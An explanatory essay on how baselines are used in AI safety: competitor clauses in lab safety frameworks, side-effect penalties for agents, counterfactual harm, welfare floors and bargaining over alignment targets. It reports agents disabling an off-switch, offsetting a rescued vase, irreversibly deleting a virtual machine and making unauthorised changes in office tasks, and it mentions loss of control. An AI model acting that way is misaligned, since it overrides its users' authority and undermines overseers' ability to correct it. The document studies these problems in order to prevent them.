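OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use something close to a pre-AI baseline to define at least some dangerous capabilities. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, having only "the best AI models as of 2023". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures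 the extra harm from misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The companies do consider competitors' models when they decide how strong their safeguards have to be.

The competitor clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announces it, and stays "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its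 first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind is more open about the reasoning in its current version, from April 2026. It says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is one of several factors it weighs when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It doesn't list competitors' models among the factors for releasing a model that can greatly speed up AI research, where the worry is partly about losing control. For protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, it may accept whatever level of security matches that of similar models elsewhere.

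Anthropic has changed its position the most. To avoid a race to the bottom, its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline except in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the early versions also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

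In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version allows it to use marginal risk to justify going ahead even when the industry's total risk is high. It must then publish how its models compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

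Anthropic has, however, made two commitments that could require it to delay. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety measures, delaying if necessary. The second commitment therefore doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

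Commitment 6 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how securely to protect it, according to Williams and colleagues. There is little point in protecting a model from theft if anyone can download an equally capable one. It is less clear whether a company may use the same argument to weaken safeguards against harmful use or behaviour.

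### Would holding back protect anyone?

If a company's model refuses to help someone with a cyberattack but a rival's model will help, that person will just use the rival's. The company may then be spending money and time on safeguards that protect no one.

Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. If one developer stopped to improve safety while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

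In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build and test their models, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He thinks this matters enormously when there are many capable developers. This is a reasonable argument for a careful company to keep competing, but a poor one for weakening its safeguards, because it assumes that those safeguards affect the risk. Releasing a model and relaxing its protections need separate justifications, since evidence that similar models already exist may support one without supporting the other.

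According to Williams and colleagues, before relaxing its safeguards a company would have to establish that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave the total risk about the same. All of this is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections as a precaution because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, since companies keep some of their safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do.

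For misuse, the total stays the same only under three conditions:

- bad actors know about the rival's risky model;
- they can switch to it without much trouble;
- using both models together gives them no extra help.

Suppose 100 people a year seek an AI model's help with the same crime, and a rival model without safeguards already exists. If all of them know about the rival and can run it, a second, better-known company that drops its safeguards helps no one new. But if 30 of them don't know about the rival or can't run it, and already have an account with the second company, 30 more people get help. Williams and colleagues think that the first two conditions are questionable and that the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

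The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's mental illness, the harm grows with the number of people using it, and the existence of a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect a company's own customers. The argument is even weaker for loss of control. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double the probability, and each might also increase the risk from the other.

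### If everyone reasons this way

Critics object that every developer could use marginal reasoning to excuse itself, and some compare AI developers with careless laboratories. Suppose a laboratory studying dangerous viruses has such poor security that it runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic. If it learned that another laboratory was just as careless, hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to carry on.

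The arithmetic supports the critics, though for a reason they don't always give. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two independent ones have a 21.4% chance between them. The second therefore adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would have added alone. That makes it unacceptable on a correct calculation of marginal risk, and defending it by pointing to the first laboratory's behaviour gets the arithmetic wrong.

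Marginal reasoning can excuse a large risk only when the harm is likely to happen anyway. If two laboratories each independently had a 90% chance of causing a pandemic, the combined chance would be 99%, so the second would add only 9 points. A rule that forbids adding more than 10 points would allow the second laboratory. It is strange for a safety rule to become more lenient as the rest of the world becomes more dangerous.

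Other fields also make comparisons of this kind. Williams and colleagues mention that biosecurity experts sometimes see little added risk in one more laboratory working with a virus that several already study, although all these laboratories are strictly regulated. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also depends on what others do, but it holds newcomers to the standard of good existing systems, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer move towards the standard of the worst ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

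OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer means it can't match a reckless rival's safeguards, but those safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. If several companies have similar clauses, one release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards at the same time. So far this is mostly a prediction. Companies also hold back on their own at times. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

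### Open-weight models

The argument from marginal risk is most common for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply and easily. It proposes reserving the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and applying only light measures to those well below them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the conclusion.

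They also acknowledge that most evaluations still don't compare open models with such baselines systematically. Developers who do can easily compare the wrong things. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can monitor users and block accounts, while an open model can run anywhere and an attacker can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge.

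Suppose that an open model and an existing closed model are equally capable, and that either would let 20% of attackers succeed if it had no safeguards. The closed model's safeguards cut this to 12%, but attackers can remove the open model's safeguards. Releasing the open model therefore raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, which a developer would miss by comparing only the models' capabilities. For this reason, Tse and colleagues say that developers should test the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make from the weights, and should set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

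An open release is also permanent. If a closed model turns out to be too dangerous, its developer can strengthen the safeguards or switch it off, and the post-AI baseline falls again. Once people have copied an open model, it stays in the baseline. Every later developer can cite it, including closed developers whose policies let them count other public models. In the ten-release example, a government alarmed by the total could return to the original baseline by ordering ten closed models withdrawn, but it could not do this with ten open ones.

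This gives the developer of an open model another reason to consider the total risk before publishing. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, because small increases in risk can compound across releases that each looked acceptable. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. Staging keeps the decision reversible for as long as possible, but it can't change what happens after the weights are released.

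Open models may also reduce some risks, because outside researchers can inspect them, and defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines without depending on a few companies. A fair estimate of marginal risk would subtract these gains, so a model that helps defenders more than attackers could have negative marginal risk. Tse and colleagues think the balance depends on whether defences can spread faster than attackers gain access to new capabilities. That seems right, so whether a given model is safe to publish could change from year to year.

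### Describing the world and assigning responsibility

Much of this dispute comes from using one baseline both to predict what a release will change and to decide who is responsible for the danger. A prediction should take the world as it is, including other companies' recklessness, because leaving out an existing dangerous model overstates what a new release changes. But a judgment about responsibility can't simply treat that recklessness as part of the background, because then each reckless company could cite the others as an excuse.

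Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines that provide no protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the worker would still have been exposed at the other four. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although the mines together caused the disease. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable.

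The comparison that works is between what happened and what would have happened if all five mines had taken precautions. It makes sense to divide up the blame only after making that comparison. Assuming that just the other four mines had protected the worker doesn't repair the test, because exposure at the fifth would then have done no harm, and the test would again clear the fifth mine.

The same approach would treat the ten releases as one decision that adds 5 points of risk. If a society were willing to accept 2 points above the pre-AI baseline, it could divide that amount among developers, much as governments allot pollution permits. A company that had used up its share could not justify exceeding it by pointing to what its rivals were doing. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to run such a scheme, but a fixed limit on the total is closer to ordinary safety practice.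 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk and then reduces the risk until it meets them.

No single developer can enforce a limit on the total risk from all developers' models. Anthropic suggests that third parties should oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards. In the meantime, it promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else's. This keeps the two baselines distinct, but it doesn't stop developers from releasing more such models.

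## Penalising an AI agent's side effects

People have so far used baselines to judge AI systems from outside, but designers can also build a baseline into the system itself. An AI agent takes a series of actions to complete a task. It often learns from a reward, a number that rises when the task goes well. The reward usually leaves out nearly everything else. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer can add penalties for broken vases and scratched floors, but nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

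Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a more general remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline state. At each step t, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase or a few eggs is 10 points. A robot that would save 2 points by walking through the vase now goes around it, but a robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette still breaks the eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid.

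### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works as long as nothing but the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first, which they call interference. The penalty measures change from the status quo rather than from the projected status quo, which is like blaming a doctor because a patient with a worsening disease is sicker than last year.

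The second baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from it, and the agent is penalised for that deviation at every step. Once it has collected the reward, its best move is to put the vase back on the belt.

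In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the rescue earns 50 points and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the deviation is penalised 1 point per step, an agent that rescues the vase immediately and leaves it alone ends with 30 points, while one that puts it back after two steps ends with about 48. Putting the vase back is called offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline to prevent this: the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. The baseline therefore includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent is penalised only if it puts the vase back. Unlike a limit on the marginal risk of each model release, this penalty adds up over many small steps.

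However, the third baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken whatever the agent did at the latest step, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it. The usual fix is to simulate and compare two futures, one following the agent's action and one following inaction. This detects the delayed breakage if the simulation is accurate and runs for long enough.

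Even a perfect simulation doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the damage. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the second baseline it would close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted. They therefore recommend returning to that baseline.

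But going back to that baseline can bring back offsetting. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both cancel the effects of an earlier action, so a penalty on every difference from the baseline encourages both. Yet closing the door prevents a by-product of the agent's task, while returning the vase undoes the task's purpose, which was to save it. The 2018 experiments found a partial solution, which is to penalise only irreversible losses. Lifting the vase off the belt then incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. But the agent can also cause, without penalty, any disturbance that someone could eventually reverse, however long that would take.

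### Measuring the deviation

The choice of d also matters. If d measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead averages how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of other goals instead. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

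penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 points if the agent does nothing. If breaking a vase reduces the last to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the penalty is 5. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total of 24, which makes the penalty proportional to the share of its abilities that the agent has changed. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in their tests.

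The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch when its operators are about to use it, because disabling the switch would preserve the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal. The disadvantage of including gains is that the penalty also applies to useful improvements.

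The off-switch also shows how easily a one-step comparison can miss a delayed effect. Suppose one of the goals gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with later points discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1 point, but it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being off.

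The future-tasks method, from the 2020 paper, rewards the agent if it could still complete some later task, such as putting flowers in the vase. On its own, this reward leads to interference again, because the agent may need the sushi for a later task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a later task only if both agents could complete it, and the amount depends on the slower of the two. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gets no credit for keeping it.

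When these methods were developed, researchers tested them in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the versions with a penalty, the agent simulated up to nine steps ahead.

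| Baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Agent never acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Agent did nothing at this step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The third baseline passed every test, but Turner and colleagues designed it with these failures in mind, and the tests didn't include the open-door case. A version that learned without simulating the future failed the off-switch test, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

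The future-tasks method became harder to compute as the worlds grew. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced the average number of side effects from 3 per attempt to about 1. These experiments are good evidence that each baseline fails in the way people expected, but weak evidence that any of them would work in a real kitchen.

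*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, also adopts the third baseline for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues, but it penalises only negative effects.

### Agents that work with software

Many of today's agents are language models that operate software, and they cause side effects in ordinary work. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) while working on a task in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

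*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found that agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% even among runs that achieved the user's goal, so a test that checks only for task success would miss these cases. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% in tasks where the instructions were clear and the risk came from the structure of the work.

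The baseline in this benchmark is what the user authorised. In a test office, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is nearly the same as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Deciding which changes are allowed is harder. A boundary based on authorisation does this more directly than a general measure of deviation, but someone has to specify the boundary for every task, which general penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

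An agent trained with penalties also needs a reward for finishing its task. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty for breaking rules along the way. When the researchers removed the reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, which they call the inaction trap. The inaction baselines have the same weakness, because an agent that does nothing never deviates from them. A system that is switched off would therefore get a perfect safety score if the score were based only on such a penalty.

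### Harm compared with a default

A penalty for changing the world takes no account of whether the change is good or bad for anyone. Definitions of harm do, because they compare how well off people are. Richens and colleagues, who measure harm from a default action, put the comparison into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))].

U is the person's utility, and E is the average over what might happen. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. An action's overall gain is its benefit minus its harm, so two actions with the same gain can have very different harms.

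Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If a treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered without it, the results for 100 patients are as follows.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
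| Survive because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 30 more people than doing nothing, so an AI adviser that maximised survival would rate them equally. Doctors systematically favour treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues, who reflect this preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

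Choosing the right value of λ is difficult. With λ = 1, treatment 2 would have to save about 87% of patients to be preferable. With λ = 100, the adviser would reject it even if it saved 99%, letting 19 more patients in every 100 die to avoid killing one in 200 who would have lived untreated. In practice, avoiding harm can mean giving up much less benefit. When Richens and colleagues modelled doses of an antipsychotic drug, a lower dose reduced the harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

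Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80, with an expected return of $100 but a large spread. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 through a trade, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies it by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant never takes the $10, because it favours reducing the spread, and it may cancel the investment altogether. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant takes the $10, because the trade always leaves Alice better off than if the assistant had left her investment alone.

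Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly. A trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug. Those figures are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients in 100, since no patient is both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues need a causal model to arrive at their estimate of 10 in 100. They also prove that such a model is needed in general, because under mild assumptions, any objective based only on observed outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment.

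Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, with survival as the default level of utility, treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills, including the 10 the disease would have killed anyway, because their definition depends on what actually caused the death. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it. The bombing harms the refugees even though they would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only the direct effect of an action and ignoring the second threat it prevented.

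Richens and colleagues illustrate their objection to the default-level test with a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The test counts the officer's decision as harm, although it made no difference. The treatments raise a similar problem. If treatment 2 is on the list of alternatives, treatment 1 counts as harming every patient whom it failed to save but treatment 2 would have cured.

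The default action also causes a problem, because two people who do the same thing can be assigned different harms if only one had a duty to do more. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a passing stranger did nothing, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, and the harm is zero. If a doctor did nothing when guidelines required treatment 1, they take treatment 1 as the default, and the expected harm of withholding it is 30 deaths per 100 patients.

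### Limits on harm to individuals

An AI system that serves many people can hardly avoid making some of them worse off than some baseline. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare while requiring that nobody falls below a floor. Their baseline is a model that picks between two responses by coin flip, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than they would under that model.

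Suppose three people share a model that answers two kinds of question. On the first kind, if the model always gives answer A instead of flipping a coin, the first two people gain 3 points each and the third loses 4. On the second kind, the best answer gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 1 points respectively.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 4 |
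| Floor of −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Floor of 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |

The model meets the floor of 0 by giving answer A to the first kind of question only 62.5% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always has the same effect as giving the people it protects extra weight in the total. Here the third person counts one and a half times as much as the others, and each point of protection lowers total welfare by half a point.

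They applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than a coin flip would have. The floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. So a floor gives those few people a good deal of power over everyone else's results.

The coin flip is a convenient zero point because it favours neither answer, but nobody now uses a model that answers at random, so someone could be above this floor and still be worse off than with the system they use today. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method allows for other floors, including one that limits each person's loss to a fraction of their best possible gain. The mathematics works equally well with any floor that everyone's welfare can reach at the same time, so it can't help us choose between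 them.

### When the system is already in charge

Designers of side-effect penalties mostly assume that an agent can do nothing and the world will carry on without it. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if an AI system is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means crashing. The system then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

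The problem extends beyond the coffee example. Under the third baseline, doing nothing is never penalised, so letting the car crash carries no penalty. If the penalty also counts gains in ability, as Turner and colleagues' does, then steering around a bend is penalised heavily, because it preserves all the options that the crash would have destroyed. The reward for driving has to outweigh that penalty at every bend for the agent to keep steering.

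One solution is to define inaction as never having switched the system on. This makes sense for a self-driving car, which would otherwise be parked at home or driven by a person, but much less sense for a system that has run an electricity grid for ten years. Without it, the operator would have kept its old staff or bought other software, and nobody knows how either would have turned out.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another possible baseline, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy in 2021: an agent that always delegates to the human. This is a good standard while the human can do the job. In Beckers and colleagues' example of the self-driving car, though, the driver has 10 seconds to respond to an alert and the car will hit the obstacle in 8, so handing over control could also lead to a crash. People also lose skills they don't practise. As they get worse at driving, the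 baseline falls, and the system looks less harmful without having improved.

Designers could also define "doing nothing" as a safe fallback. Under the rules Beckers and colleagues describe, if the driver doesn't respond to an alert, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car on most roads, but it isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

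The remaining option is to compare the system with a competent operator, as the UK's law on automated vehicles does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something similar for the winding road, where the baseline could be to follow the road, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. Comparing the system with a competent operator also changes the baseline's purpose. In their 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. That suits a robot that has just entered a room. But a system that people already depend on is more like the doctor than the passing stranger, and it can cause a great deal of harm by doing nothing.

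An AI agent's designers therefore have to decide what the people who rely on it are entitled to expect before they can measure its side effects. They should probably decide this before handing control to the agent, while people still know how to do the job and can test whether the fallback works.

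## Aligning one AI with people who disagree

Penalties and floors limit the harm an AI system may do, but its designers still have to choose its alignment target, which is what they build it to pursue. People disagree about what that target should be, and if a system pursues only its owner's values, everyone else depends on the owner being right.

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, proposes choosing the AI's target through a bargain among the moral views people hold. Lloyd argues that two other ways of taking everyone's views into account can miss an attractive compromise. One is a moral parliament, in which real or simulated members represent the different views and vote. The other has the AI score every option by each view, weight the scores by how many people hold each view, and choose the option with the highest average.

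*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treats the theories as the parties to a bargain. The scores in the next table come from one of the paper's examples, but here the parties are two groups of people deciding what an AI should prioritise.

| | Growth supporters (60%) | Conservation supporters (40%) |
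|---|---|---|
| Growth plan | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced plan | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Conservation plan | 0 | 1 |

The growth plan wins a majority vote, although the balanced plan would give both groups most of what they want. The balanced plan has the higher average score, 0.7 to 0.6, but only because both groups' scores run from 0 to 1. Moral views have no common unit. If the growth supporters' scores ran from 0 to 10, the growth plan would average 6 and the balanced plan about 4.5. If the scores are multiplied, as in Nash's bargaining solution, the balanced plan wins on either scale. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) associates adding with utilitarianism and multiplying with contractualism, which seeks a solution everyone involved would agree to.

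In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) also supports this idea for a future with AGI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. John argues that giving everyone's values some influence is a hedge against the wrong moral theory controlling everything. If a few things are astronomically more valuable than the rest, a future shaped by many views has a good chance of including at least some of them.

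People who are very confident in one moral view may not want this hedge, because they might prefer a small chance of a future devoted entirely to that view over a guaranteed compromise. Other critics doubt that there will be a single AI with a single target, since companies now adapt their models to millions of uses, and trade already helps people with different aims get more of what they want. They also complain that being responsive to everyone's values is a goal with no method for reaching it. Bargaining theory supplies a method, but it requires a disagreement point.

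### Nash's solution and an alternative

In 1950, Nash described a bargaining problem as a set of achievable outcomes together with a disagreement point, d. Each outcome gives every party i a utility u_i, and the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes. His solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n),

among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

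- No other outcome would make one party better off and none worse off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility scale doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome, an axiom known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof for two parties starts with the outcome that has the highest product of gains and rescales the utilities so that each party gains exactly 1 there. In every other achievable outcome, the gains add up to at most 2, because otherwise some lottery between that outcome and the chosen one would have a higher product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were achievable, the first two axioms would require an equal split of 1 each. The real options are a subset of these pairs and include the equal split, so by the last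 axiom it is still the solution.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, replacing the last axiom with one under which a party can't lose when its opportunities improve. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. It therefore uses both the disagreement point and an ideal point, usually unreachable, at which every party would get its maximum gain.

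Garrido-Merchán compares the rules on the division of a pie. One party's utility is its share, x. The other party is risk-averse, with utility √(1 − x), so it gains most from its first few slices. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the utility it would get from the whole pie. Both value the whole pie at 1, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618. The risk-averse party gets less than half under both rules because a small piece satisfies it fairly well, but it gets more under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

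The split changes much more if the risk-averse party has something to fall back on. Suppose it would get a quarter of the pie, which it values at 0.5, if the talks failed.

| What the risk-averse party gets without a deal | Other party's share, Nash | Other party's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| A quarter of the pie | 0.411 | 0.406 |

Switching rules moves the split by five percentage points at most, while changing the default moves it by more than twenty.

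### How the default decides the outcome

The default can also reverse the choice between two options, as it did with policies P and Q. Suppose a global worldview cares about suffering everywhere, while a local worldview cares mostly about its own community. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 points to the global worldview and 10 to the local one, and option B is worth 4 and 6. The worst possible outcome, which would include immense suffering around the world, is 10,000 points below the status quo for the global worldview but only 2 points below it for the local one.

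| | Gains over the status quo (global, local) | Product | Gains over the worst outcome (global, local) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2, 10 | 20 | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 |
| Option B | 4, 6 | 24 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 |

B wins when gains are measured from the status quo, and A wins when they are measured from the worst outcome, although nobody's opinion of either option has changed. The winner changes because the options are ranked by the product of the two worldviews' gains, which depends on proportional changes. Measured from the status quo, choosing B over A doubles the global worldview's gain and reduces the local worldview's by 40%, so the product rises. Measured from the worst outcome, the same choice raises the global worldview's gain by only 0.02% and reduces the local worldview's by a third, so the product falls.

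A much less extreme default can have this effect. If the default lies *a* points below the status quo for the global worldview and *b* points below it for the local one, A wins whenever *a* is greater than 1 + *b*/2. When *b* is zero, *a* only has to be greater than 1.

Lotteries and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule don't remove the problem. If the parties can agree on a lottery, Nash's rule gives B a 75% chance if the default is the status quo and no chance if it is the worst outcome. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the same change of default lowers B's chance from 56% to less than 0.1%.

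### Who gains from a default

In both examples, the outcome favours whoever has less to gain from a deal. Nash's rule gives an extra point more weight when the party receiving it has gained less so far. One point for a party that has gained 5 counts as much as two points for a party that has gained 10. A party that likes the default gains little from any agreement, so its remaining demands get more weight.

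Suppose two groups are dividing 100 points. If both would get nothing without a deal, they get 50 each. If one would get 40 without a deal, it ends up with 70, because the groups split only the remaining 60. A group that is already at its favourite outcome can block every change. With the status quo as the default, people who are happy with the world as it is therefore have more influence over the AI than people who suffer in it. Designers could exclude groups that block everything, but they would then have to decide who counts as obstinate.

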